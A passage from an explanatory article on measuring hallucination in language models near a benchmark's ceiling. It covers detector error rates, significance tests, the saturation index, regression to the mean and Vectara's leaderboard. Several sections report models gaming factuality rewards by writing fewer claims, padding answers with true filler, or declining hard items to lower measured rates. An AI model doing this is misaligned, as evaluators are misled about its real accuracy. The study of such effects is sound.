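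The observed hallucination rate fell from 2.8% for the original Qwen3-32B to 0.6% after training. Some of that drop is probably real, since the penalties blocked the crudest tricks. But a fall in false alarms alone could in principle account for all of it, because the false-alarm rate could have been as high as 2.8% before training and cannot have been much above 0.6% afterward. In the developers' blind comparison on real insurance queries, a larger model from the same project had a factuality rate of 92.5%, against 89.6% for a general model with the same business fine-tuning. This is better evidence of fewer errors, but it reflects the project's whole training program and can't isolate the effect of the HHEM reward.

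A model can also raise its score by writing less. If each claim in a summary has an independent 1% chance of being false, a ten-claim summary has a 9.6% chance of containing an error and a five-claim summary has a 4.9% chance. Halving the length nearly halves the hallucination rate without making each claim more likely to be true. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models rewarded for factual answers learned to give overly brief or uninformative ones. Adding a reward for making as many claims as the original model restored the detail but increased the risk of hallucination.

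Even a score that counts individual claims can reward very short answers. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five published methods and checked its claims against web searches. When asked for biographies, the original model made about 28 claims per answer, and on average 35.1% of an answer's claims were supported. The model retrained with FAITH had the highest share, 37.4%, but averaged 0.6 claims per answer. On a second set of prompts, it often made no claims, and its score was 10.1% with those answers counted as zero and 78.1% with them excluded.

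Padding an answer with true material can also raise its score. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) appended random sentences from the source to flawed summaries. Scores on most of the six metrics they tested rose disproportionately, in many cases by as much as when a person corrected the error. Adding the meaningless fragment "the document discusses" raised one false claim's score from 0.005 to 0.49. They did not test HHEM, but several of the six metrics are also small models trained to compare a text with its source. Amatya and colleagues suspected that FactGRPO, one of their five methods, encouraged similar padding, because its reward rises with every supported claim, relevant or not. The evidence for this is weaker, since irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of its biographies, no more often than with the other methods that gave long answers.

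### What human relabeling must check

People can find out which row of the table applies by labeling a sample of the model's outputs themselves, both with and without the mitigation method. They need both samples to see whether d and f have changed.

Rereading only the flagged outputs exposes false alarms but not missed hallucinations, which are all among the outputs that the detector passed. False alarms make up a growing share of the flags as a model improves, rising in the earlier example from 29 of 61 at a true rate of 4% to 29 of 45 at 2%. At a 4% true rate, the missed hallucinations are in 8 of the 939 summaries that passed, so a random sample of 100 of those would contain fewer than one on average. Annotators should also record the number of claims and the amount of copied text, since a fall in hallucinations means little if the summaries have become half as long.

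Once the error rates are known, solving the formula for p gives the true rate:

p = (observed rate − f) / (d − f)

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, which comes from disease screening, together with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in d and f. The correction can give badly wrong results if researchers measure the error rates once and apply them to two different models. In the third and fourth rows of the table, where nothing improved, using the old error rates would wrongly adjust the observed 4.5% to a true rate of about 2%.

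Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening with real data, though the task was answering biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's d − f was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The raw judgments put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

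Near the ceiling, measuring the detector's error rates separately for each model version takes a lot of labeling. Suppose annotators label 500 sound summaries from each version of the strong model to measure the detector's false-alarm rate. Even if they knew the detection rate exactly and had unlimited detector scores, the corrected fall from 4% to 2% would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, too large to rule out chance. Comparing human labels on 500 summaries from each version would give a smaller standard error, about 1.1 points.

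A method called PPI++ combines the human labels with the detector's scores. It starts from the hallucination rate in the human-labeled sample and adjusts it according to how the detector's scores on that sample differ from its scores on the full test. If the detector is poor, the adjustment shrinks toward zero and the result depends almost entirely on the human labels. Fiedler found PPI++ the most reliable of the corrections tested, but it still overstated Gemma's lead on the biology questions, estimating it at about 15 points.

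Human labels also contain errors. The *FaithBench* annotators sometimes agreed no better than chance in their first round, and reached good agreement only after discussing their differences. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, two annotators gave the same label to 78% of the claims. A small shift in how strictly people label can produce or erase a two-point effect. Annotators should therefore decide in advance whether benign additions count as hallucinations, and label the summaries in mixed order without knowing which version of the model wrote them.

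## How can a ceiling effect be detected?

A high baseline is a reason to suspect a ceiling effect but doesn't establish one. At a 97% consistency rate, a test with 20,000 summaries still has 600 failures to fix, while a test with 100 has only three. Researchers can run four checks before trying the mitigation method to find out whether a test still has room to show an improvement.

### Count the failures

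A mitigation method can show gains only on items that the baseline fails. When a model summarizes the same articles with and without the method, researchers can compare the two verdicts on each article. If the method has no effect, a changed verdict is as likely to go from pass to fail as from fail to pass. McNemar's exact test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, gives the probability that the changes would then split at least as unevenly as they did.

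The test can show a significant gain at the 5% level only if the baseline fails at least six articles. Suppose it fails five, and the method fixes all five and spoils none. If the method had no real effect, five changes would all go in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, so the result is not significant. With six failures, the probability is 3.1%. A model with a 98% consistency rate on 200 summaries fails only four, so no method could show a significant gain over it on those summaries.

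Researchers should also read the failed items, because some will be false alarms and others may come from faults in the test. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines CORE-Bench, in which AI agents try to reproduce the results of published papers by running the papers' code. Once the best agents were scoring near the ceiling, the team found 15 errors in the hardest version's tasks, such as wrong answer keys, and 20 tasks that agents could solve by a shortcut. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems.

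One run can't show every item the baseline might fail, because its results can vary between runs. Ten runs give a better idea of which articles the model almost never gets wrong, and those articles can't contribute to an improvement. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applies a similar idea across models, counting an item as saturated if the strongest reference models all solve it. The study varied the number of models that had to succeed from three to eight. Weaker models could still fail some of the saturated items, so a mitigation test needs to check for saturation on the baseline itself.

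In the extreme case, every arm gets a perfect score, including the controls. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a testing program for AI applications, mentions a measure where this happened. Without a control arm, the developers could have wrongly credited the 100% to the component they were testing.

### Look for scores piled up at the top

A pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show how close each summary is to the maximum score, so the next check uses the detector's raw scores. Medical researchers check questionnaires in a similar way, and commonly count it as a ceiling effect if more than 15% of people get the maximum score.

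That rule can miss a large ceiling effect. *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Psychometric Properties of the Danish Version* tested a questionnaire about patients' satisfaction with anti-clotting drugs. Only 10.3% of patients scored the maximum of 75, which is within the rule's limit. But the researchers also used the smallest detectable change, which is the smallest change in one person's score that can be distinguished from measurement noise. By that standard, the 43.1% of patients who scored above 69 were too close to the maximum for the questionnaire to detect an improvement in any one of them.

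The stricter check also applies to HHEM. Researchers can run the baseline several times on the same articles and measure how much each article's score varies. If scores typically vary by 0.05 and most summaries already score above 0.95, few summaries could individually show an improvement larger than that variation. Scores may also cluster slightly below 1, since even an exact copy of the source can score less than 1. This check provides only a warning, because an average over thousands of summaries can reveal changes too small to detect in any one.

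Scores can also cluster because the detector can't tell good outputs from flawed ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of replacing one judge model with another, found that a Mistral judge gave the same score in 93% of its calls. Its average scores for clean and flawed outputs differed by only 0.243, below the study's minimum of 0.30. A plot of that judge's scores would make nearly all the outputs look equally good because the judge was bad at telling them apart.

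### Compare the confidence interval with the ceiling

A 95% confidence interval shows which true rates are compatible with the observed score. The simplest version extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, but it fails at the ceiling. If an agent solves 39 out of 39 tasks, the estimated variance is 1 × 0 = 0, so the interval has no width and includes only a true rate of 100%, even though 39 tasks can't rule out a lower rate.

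The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate that could plausibly have produced the score. For a perfect score on n items, its lower limit is n / (n + 3.84). On the corrected CORE-Bench, which has 39 tasks, Nadgir and colleagues give the top agent 100%, with an interval from 91.0% to 100%. The next agents scored 97.4%, each with an interval from 86.8% to 99.5%. The test can't distinguish these agents, and it couldn't show that an improved version of any of them was better.

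A Wilson interval reaches 100% only when every item passes, so it is more useful to compare the interval for a hallucination score with the practical ceiling. Suppose false alarms put that ceiling at 97%, and a model scores 96% on 500 summaries. The interval runs from 93.9% to 97.4%, which includes the ceiling, so the model may have no detectable hallucinations left. With the same score on 5,000 summaries, the interval runs from 95.4% to 96.5%, and the model almost certainly has at least half a point to gain. An interval that includes the ceiling can therefore mean that the test needs more articles.

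### Run a positive control

A positive control is a change whose effect researchers know in advance. If the control doesn't change the benchmark score, then an unchanged score after applying a mitigation method is not evidence against the method.

A rating method can be tested by making a model worse on purpose, which is easy, and checking whether the ratings fall. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of judge models that rate customer-service agents, ran one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 12 configurations. Four had damaging settings, such as an output limit so low that it cut off the agent's messages. These four averaged 0.05 on an automatic check of task completion, compared with 0.65 for the rest, so any rating method that failed to rank them last was faulty. *Litmus* (2026), which describes a tool for designing evaluation metrics, uses a graded version of this test, corrupting outputs in five increasingly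 severe steps to see whether the score changes.

To check a hallucination benchmark for a ceiling effect, researchers can reword its prompts. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) found that edited prompts raised a hallucination severity score in 81.6% of 1,000 cases, and by at least 20 points in 70.8%. Researchers can also insert errors into sound summaries, as Jing and colleagues did with the Expedia conversations. The errors should be about as subtle as the model's own. If researchers insert one error into each of 100 summaries in a set of 1,000 sound ones, and the detector has an 80% detection rate and a 3% false-alarm rate, the measured consistency rate should fall by about 7.7 points.

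But a worsening control can't reveal a ceiling effect by itself. A score of 97% has 97 points of room to fall, so it can drop sharply when errors are inserted even if it can't rise when summaries improve. Researchers also need an improving control, such as having people correct every hallucination in a sample of the baseline's summaries and then running the detector again. If the baseline scores 96.5% and the corrected summaries score 97%, removing hallucinations can raise the score by only about half a point.

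The number of corrections shows why the score has so little room to improve. If the annotators found almost nothing to correct, the model is close to perfect on these articles. If they corrected 80 of the 1,000 summaries and the score rose by only half a point, the detector is missing most of the errors.

### The saturation index

The four checks apply to one model on one test. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) asked in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* whether whole benchmarks can still separate the best models. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near its ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. Models bunched together at 40%, for example, may separate again when someone finds a better way to train them.

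Their saturation index starts from the best score on a benchmark, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and compares the gap between them with the expected noise:

- Effective number of items: m = n^α, where n is the real number of items and α is 0.5 by default
- Standard error of the gap: SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m)
- Gap in standard errors: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- Saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call values of 0.7 or more "high" and 0.9 or more "very high". Of the 60 benchmarks they studied, 29 reached 0.7, including 14 that reached 0.9. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had an index of 0.55, or "moderate".

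The choice of α matters a great deal. Suppose the best model on a 1,000-item benchmark scores 99.3% and the fifth best scores 98.5%.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of items | 32 | 1,000 |
| Standard error of the gap | 2.62 points | 0.47 points |
| Gap in standard errors | 0.31 | 1.72 |
| Saturation index | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Label | Very high | Low |

Both columns use the same models, scores and items. The formula counts all 1,000 items when α is 1, but only the square root of that number, about 32, when α is 0.5. This makes the standard error 5.6 times as large, so a gap of 0.8 points can no longer be distinguished from noise.

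Akhtar and colleagues shrank the sample because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with full sample sizes the largest would have such small standard errors that they would hardly ever look saturated. The default setting makes benchmarks of different sizes easier to compare, but it doesn't estimate the real noise in any one of them. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 left the benchmarks in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% kept the same label. Raising α can only lower the index, so at most 29 benchmarks could count as highly saturated with full sample sizes. The researchers also found that larger benchmarks were less saturated, which is partly because the formula includes n.

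Even when the label is "low", the models may not be distinguishable. The gap in the right-hand column is 1.72 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The index would have to drop to about 0.02 for the gap to be significant.

The index also cannot separate saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, found high index values on two question-answering benchmarks, Natural Questions and QuAC, even though scores were well below perfect, and attributes this to ambiguity that no model can resolve. That may be right, but ordinary stagnation would produce the same values. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, sensibly conclude that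 the index measures how closely the scores of a particular group of models are bunched, and that no raw score marks the point of saturation.

The index is unsuitable for a before-and-after test of a mitigation method because it ignores how much the model under test can still improve. LiveBench's top models have similar scores, but they are about 21 points below 100%. On a hypothetical 1,000-item benchmark where the best model scores 99.9% and the fifth best scores 95%, the default index is a "low" 0.21, yet the best model can gain only 0.1 points.

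The index also treats the two scores as independent, although a before-and-after test can compare verdicts article by article. Suppose a method raises one model's score from 98.5% to 99.3% on the same 1,000 articles, cutting failures from 15 to seven. If it fixed eight summaries and introduced no new failures, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.008, which is strong evidence of an improvement. If it fixed 12 and introduced four new failures, the p-value is 0.08, and the gain could be due to chance. The saturation index is the same in both cases because it depends only on the two scores and the number of items.

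### Regression to the mean

Another way to look for a ceiling effect is to check whether models with higher baselines gain less. But chance alone can create that pattern, through regression to the mean. An unusually good or bad result is partly luck, and the luck usually doesn't repeat.

Suppose every summary has a 10% chance of containing a hallucination, whatever the article. Out of 1,000 summaries, about 100 fail. A researcher applies a method to those 100 articles, generates new summaries, and finds that 10 fail. A method that does nothing would produce the same apparent 90% improvement, because each new summary again has a 90% chance of passing. If the researcher had also applied the method to the other 900 articles, about 90 of their new summaries would have failed, bringing the total back to about 100.

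The illusion can be even larger for strong models. If every summary has a 2% chance of hallucination, rerunning only the failures shows a 98% "improvement" even without the method. But some articles are harder than others, and if the same few fail every time, rerunning them changes nothing. The size of the illusion therefore depends on how the risk is spread over the articles. Researchers can learn this only by rerunning the failures without the method. If 10 of the 100 failures recur without the method and five recur with it, the method probably had some effect, but the relative reduction is 50% rather than 95%.

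Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran this kind of comparison on small models that write programs. When a program failed its tests, the model got up to eight more tries. With the test results to guide it, a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised its success rate from 56.6% to 68.8%, an apparent gain of 12.2 points from feedback. But when it started again from the original prompt, without seeing its failed program, the rate rose to 74.9%, which was higher than with feedback.

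Retrying doesn't always help much. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found an average gain of 2.45% when small models were told only that their answer was wrong and that they should try again. Researchers therefore can't assume a standard correction for retries and have to measure the effect in each experiment.

The same problem arises when researchers pick the best of many results. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) searched automatically for better prompts on two text-classification tasks. When the search compared prompts on 16 examples, the winning prompts appeared to gain 25.0 points on each task. On fresh examples, the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 examples, the apparent gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9.

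Selection can also make a method look worse than it is. If researchers choose strong models by their scores on the test, some of those models scored high partly by luck, and their scores will tend to fall on the next run. This drop hides part of any real improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* avoided the problem in its follow-up runs by choosing the starting prompt in advance instead of taking the highest scorer.

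### Noise in plots of gain against baseline

A plot of gain against baseline has the same bias, even without any selection. The gain is the second score minus the first, so bad luck in the first score lowers the baseline and raises the gain by the same amount, and good luck does the reverse. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, a guide for brain stimulation researchers, calls this mathematical coupling and explains that it makes the expected correlation negative.

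Suppose the models' true consistency rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the noise in each score has one of 1.5 points, and a method raises every model's true rate by the same amount. The slope of gain against the observed baseline should be zero, but noise makes it:

−(noise variance) / (true variance + noise variance) = −2.25 / (9 + 2.25) = −0.2

A model with an observed baseline of 98% will therefore appear to gain 1.6 points less than one at 90%, even though the method helped both equally. This difference is easy to mistake for a ceiling effect or for evidence that the method works better on weaker models. If the models had no true differences, the slope of gain against observed baseline would be −1.

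Medical researchers have made this mistake with blood-pressure drugs. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, many trials reported larger drops in patients who started with higher pressure, and researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in those patients. The pattern disappeared with appropriate statistical methods.

Dividing the gain by the headroom doesn't remove the bias, because the noisy baseline is part of both. Stroke researchers face this problem when they compare patients' recovery with their headroom, the distance between their initial score and the maximum. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* shows that the slope of recovery against headroom and the slope of the final score against the initial score always add up to 1. If the final score is unrelated to the initial score, the recovery slope is therefore 1, and recovery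 seems to match the headroom exactly. The recovery slope is also 1 if every patient reaches the maximum.

Researchers can remove the coupling by running the baseline twice. They use the first run's score to place each model on the horizontal axis and subtract the second run's score from the score with the method, so luck in the first run doesn't affect the gain. If a model always gives the same output for the same article, a second run would only repeat the first, so the two baselines should use different articles. With separate baselines, the expected slope in the example becomes zero. The horizontal axis still contains noise, so a real relationship would look about a fifth weaker than it is.

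### Two direct tests of headroom

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, tested whether headroom predicts gains. They studied software that repeatedly revises a model's instructions to improve them, and recorded how much each revision changed the model's accuracy. Average baseline accuracy ranged from 70% on common-sense questions to 97% on arithmetic problems. If the ceiling had limited the gains, revisions with more headroom should have gained more. The Spearman correlation between headroom and gain, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was only 0.047 (p = 0.053), and Gong and Wen concluded that ceiling effects made a minor contribution.

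Their result is weaker evidence against ceiling effects than it seems. A ceiling limits a revision only if the revision would otherwise have gained more than the available room, and many revisions gained nothing or did harm. On the arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy could rise by only about three points but could fall much further. Revisions that added general instructions such as "make sure to" did about ten points worse there than other revisions, mostly because of one of the two datasets. Mixing such losses with small gains can hide the ceiling's effect on methods that work. Task type also explained little, only 0.3% of the variation after adjustment for headroom. And if the headroom and the gain were calculated from the same measurement of the old prompt's accuracy, errors in that measurement would push their correlation upward, so even 0.047 could be noise.

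Strozzi's self-training study instead compared the share of headroom closed on different types of programming task, to test whether training helped most where the model was weakest. Any type with a low baseline might appear to improve more, so the study included a control type that started about as low as the weak one. Strozzi would credit the weak type's larger gain to its weakness only if it beat both the control and an easier type. The table shows the share of headroom each type closed in two rounds of training, on an easier and a harder set of 200 tasks.

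| Task type | Round 1, easier set | Round 1, harder set | Round 2, easier set | Round 2, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11.1% | 8.2% | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| Easy | 7.4% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Low-baseline control | 5.3% | 4.7% | 1.9% | 9.8% |

In round 1, the weak type closed the most headroom on both sets, as expected if training helps most where the model is weakest. In round 2, its lead on the easier set depended on a single task, and it closed the least headroom on the harder set. All these figures come from one random seed, and Strozzi moved them to an appendix because the round 1 pattern did not repeat.

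A hallucination study could use the same kind of control. To test a method that targets wrong numbers, researchers could pick two groups of articles with the same baseline hallucination rate, one in which the model mostly gets numbers wrong and one in which it mostly gets names wrong. The groups would have equal headroom and similar regression to the mean, so a larger gain on the first would be evidence that the method works as intended.

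## Does a harder test restore the room?

Vectara replaced its hallucination leaderboard in November 2025 because the best models had bunched together at the top. The new test gave some models far more headroom than the old one and others almost none.

### The old leaderboard

In the old test, each model summarized about 1,000 short documents, most of them CNN and Daily Mail news stories. Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard* preserves the standings of August 12, 2025. Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 0.6%, and the next four models were between 0.7% and 0.9%. In all, 25 models were below 2%. The weakest model, falcon-7B-instruct, was at 29.9%, so the test still left weak models plenty of room to improve.

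According to the leaderboard's notes, the rates count only the 831 documents that every model summarized, which means the leader, Finix, failed on five. No method can show a significant gain on the same articles unless the baseline has at least six failures, so even a flawless model could not have significantly beaten Finix. The notes may be out of date, because some listed rates, such as 0.9%, don't match any whole number of failures out of 831. If all 1,000 documents counted, Finix had six failures, and only a flawless model could have significantly beaten it. The Wilson interval for five failures in 831 runs from 0.3% to 1.4%, which includes the scores of the top 14 models.

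The ranking also had little to do with general ability. GPT-3.5-Turbo hallucinated on 1.9% of the documents, slightly less often than the much newer GPT-4.1 and under half as often as Claude 4 Opus (4.8%). Qwen3-0.6B hallucinated on 3.7%, and Llama-3.1-405B, which is almost 700 times as large, on 3.9%. A very small model can apparently summarize a short news story about as faithfully as a very large one.

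### The new leaderboard

The replacement has 7,731 articles. Vectara classes 3,792 as low complexity and 3,939 as high complexity. They cover ten subject areas, including law, medicine and finance, and are up to 32,000 tokens long. The low-complexity articles include a first-person account of panic attacks, while the high-complexity ones include a technical manual's explanation of which pins on a processor determine how it starts up.

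At launch, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%, with models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM not far behind. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, hallucinated on 13.6% and missed the top 25. Several other models that reason at length before answering exceeded 10%. Four models show how unevenly the change of test affected the scores:

| Model | Old test, August 2025 | New test, November 2025 |
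|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% to 4.9%, depending on the reasoning setting | over 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| Grok-4 | 4.8% | over 10% |

Whether a baseline is strong therefore depends on both the model and the test. On the old test, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite both looked strong, with two or three points left to gain. On the new one, gpt-oss-120b has more than ten points of headroom, so a mitigation method that seemed useless for it might work well. Flash-Lite has hardly more room than before. A researcher who sorts models into "weak" and "strong" by reputation, or by their scores on another benchmark, could easily misclassify them.

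Part of the improvement comes from the number of articles. At a rate of 3.3%, Flash-Lite has about 255 failures to fix on the new test. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a method that halves the odds of hallucination takes about 1,440 summaries per arm at that rate, and the test has more than five times as many. At the old leader's 0.6%, it would take about 7,900. If Vectara had kept its easy news stories but collected 7,731 of them, the test would have been almost large enough to detect such a method, with 46 failures instead of five or six. The method would still have lowered the hallucination rate by only 0.3 points, but researchers could have distinguished that gain from chance.

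### Does the new test measure the same thing?

Vectara changed the documents, the prompt and the detector, which makes it hard to say why the rates rose.

The old prompt instructed the model to write a concise summary of the core information and stick to the passage. The new one also forbids inference and outside knowledge, and caps the summary at 20% of the article's length. These additions should have lowered the hallucination rate if they had any effect, so the prompt is probably not the reason for the rise. It may still have changed the ranking. A model that reasons at length might be more likely to add a conclusion that the article doesn't state, and the new prompt makes that a clear violation. This is a guess, which could be tested by running the old prompt on the new articles.

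The detector changed from HHEM-2.1 to HHEM-2.3, the version DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* lists for the new test. A better detector would catch more real hallucinations, but technical manuals and very long articles might also cause more false alarms. Judging by the observed rates, false alarms can't be much above 3.3% for Flash-Lite's summaries but could in principle reach 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro's. Some detectors are biased against heavy paraphrase, so if Gemini 3 Pro rewords its sources more freely, part of the ten-point gap between the two models could reflect style. People could check this by rereading a few hundred of the summaries HHEM flagged. Vectara has published the old summaries, so anyone with access to HHEM-2.3 could rescore them to see how much of the rise comes from the detector.

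The best evidence that the articles affect hallucination rates comes from comparisons within the new test, which used the same prompt and detector for every model. Vectara found consistently higher rates on high-complexity articles than on low-complexity ones. Rates also generally rose with article length when Vectara sorted the articles into ten groups by length.

Longer articles can raise a model's failure rate without raising its error rate per claim, because they allow longer summaries. Under the 20% cap, a 500-word article allows a summary of 100 words, while a 20,000-word article allows one of 4,000. At the 1% error rate per claim used earlier, a summary with 50 claims has a 39.5% chance of containing an error, compared with 9.6% for one with ten. The extra headroom is real because readers would encounter those errors, but a method could use up some of it just by making the model write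 shorter summaries.

The two tests may also rank models by different abilities. If Vectara ran GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, GPT-5 had a lower hallucination rate than Flash-Lite on the old test (1.4% against 2.9%) but a much higher one on the new test. A test that was only harder would raise both rates but keep the models in the same order. The old gap was only about 2.1 standard errors, though, so the reversal might be partly luck.

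### Answer rate

The two leaderboards also treat refusals differently. The old one dropped a document from every model's score if any model refused to summarize it, often because a harmless word had set off a content filter. This wasted documents, but all the models were scored on the same ones. The new one drops only the articles that the model being scored declined, and its prompt gives models a sentence to use when declining, "I am unable to summarize this text."

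Suppose a model hallucinates on 30% of the hardest twentieth of articles and on 4% of the rest, for an overall rate of 5.3% if it summarizes everything. If a mitigation method teaches it to decline the hardest twentieth, the rate falls to 4%, a relative reduction of about a quarter, although none of its summaries has improved. Its answer rate would be 95%, just high enough for Vectara's launch chart of the top 25. Users may well prefer a refusal to a false summary, so the change could still be worthwhile. Researchers can separate better summarizing from more frequent refusal by comparing hallucination rates only on articles that the model summarized both with and without the method, and reporting the change in answer rate alongside them.

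Refusals can also create headroom unrelated to what a model knows. *SimpleQA Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a test of 1,000 short factual questions, for which Epoch reports the share answered correctly. When Epoch gave models only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, so it could not have scored above 18% whatever it knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers, and the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

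That makes the score a cleaner measure of knowledge but a worse measure of hallucination. Under the new instruction, a wrong guess scores the same as an abstention, so a method that trains a model to detect when it lacks the answer can't raise the score.

### Rarer facts and fewer easy questions

Test designers can also make room for improvement by choosing questions that models get wrong. Human workers wrote the questions behind SimpleQA Verified to be difficult for GPT-4, and later filtering favored questions that were hard for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Decoder reports that FACTS Parametric, a test of what models remember, similarly favors Wikipedia facts that are difficult for simple models. The models used for filtering make poor baselines afterward because of regression to the mean.

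Another option is to delete questions that have become too easy. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The current version leaves out the saturated questions, and most models score lower as a result (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

Deleting easy questions creates less room for measuring improvement than it seems to. Suppose a model answers 5,100 of 6,000 questions correctly, including 2,000 that it never gets wrong. Removing those 2,000 lowers its accuracy from 85% to 77.5%. A method that fixes 90 of its 900 errors would gain 1.5 points on the full test and 2.25 on the shorter one. But the method still fixes a tenth of the same 900 errors, and a paired significance test gives the same result. The shorter test costs less to run, which is a good reason to prefer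 it. Mixing versions is a larger danger, because someone who compares a baseline from the full test with a new score from the shorter one could conclude that a useful method did harm.

### Scoring each claim

Counting false claims instead of failed summaries helps when outputs contain several errors. If a method removes two of the three false claims in a long summary, the summary still fails, but its count of false claims falls by two-thirds.

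Claim-level scoring reduces headroom when a strong model writes short outputs. Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries with ten claims each, and 20 of the summaries contain one false claim. Its consistency rate is 98%, but 99.8% of its claims are true, so the headroom shrinks from two percentage points to 0.2. A mitigation still has only 20 errors to fix, even though there are now 10,000 claims to score. Claim-level scoring is therefore more useful on texts like Vectara's longest articles than on the old leaderboard's news stories.

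### Fresh questions

Models can also reach the ceiling because they saw the answers in training. Epoch suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct saw the SimpleQA Verified questions. Testers can guard against this by writing new questions for each round or keeping some private. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions in AA-Omniscience. The average difference was only 0.2 points, with the public questions slightly harder, so leaked answers evidently did not raise the scores.

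New questions restore room to measure improvement only to the extent that the old score came from memorized answers. A model that can summarize short news stories well will still score near the ceiling on a thousand new ones. Researchers also need to test the model with and without the mitigation method on the same new set, because differences in difficulty between two sets would add noise to the comparison.

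### Stricter thresholds

A detector with a stricter threshold flags more outputs, which lowers the baseline's measured performance without any new test material. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (Tang, Chatterjee and Garg, 2025) shows how this changes a method's apparent effect. The researchers used ALMA-7B-R, a strong translation model, and a detector that compares the meaning of a sentence with that of its translation. The detector's hallucination score rises as the two meanings diverge, and the researchers counted a translation as a hallucination if it scored 0.5 or above.

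They had the model translate millions of English news sentences and collected its hallucinated translations. For each one, they generated alternatives, picked the best, and kept it if it scored below 0.5. They then trained the model on these pairs with a variant of DPO, mixing in general translation data to preserve quality. The table shows how many translations the detector flagged before and after training, in a test of 500,000 new sentences.

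| Threshold | English to German | Relative reduction | Average of five languages | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39 to 1 | 97% | 599 to 24 | 96% |
| 0.45 | 59 to 6 | 90% | 1,606 to 209 | 87% |
| 0.4 | 199 to 111 | 44% | 5,044 to 1,282 | 75% |

The first row supports using large tests. In German, 99.99% of the baseline's sentences were already free of detected hallucinations, yet the improvement is still unmistakable. However, the team had to translate ten million sentences into German to find 673 hallucinations for the training data.

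Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 flags more translations and gives the method more room to improve. The average gain rises from 0.12 to 0.80 percentage points, while the relative reduction falls from 96% to 75%. The method therefore looks better under the stricter standard when measured in points, but worse when measured by relative reduction. Tang and colleagues say the performance gap narrows as the threshold falls, which is true only of the relative reduction.

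German is an extreme but clear example of the problem. In the other four languages, the reduction at a threshold of 0.4 was between 65% and 78%. In German, 160 translations scored between 0.4 and 0.5 before training and 110 did afterward, a fall of only 31%. Many of these may be acceptable translations that the detector wrongly flags, which training could not be expected to remove. Native speakers had confirmed serious errors in 87% of the German translations flagged at 0.5, and Tang and colleagues warn that the line between hallucination and sound translation blurs at lower thresholds. Alternatively, the errors may be real but milder than those the method learned to avoid. The training target may also have contributed, because a replacement translation that scored 0.45 counted as a success.

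The same trade-off applies to HHEM, where a stricter threshold is a higher one. A threshold of 0.7 would reject the earlier California example, a fully supported statement that HHEM scores at 0.65. Some of the extra headroom would therefore consist of true statements, which a method could get past the threshold only by changing how the model words them. Before adopting a stricter threshold, researchers should have people label a sample of the outputs that score between the old threshold and the new one.

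### Which factuality tests still have room?

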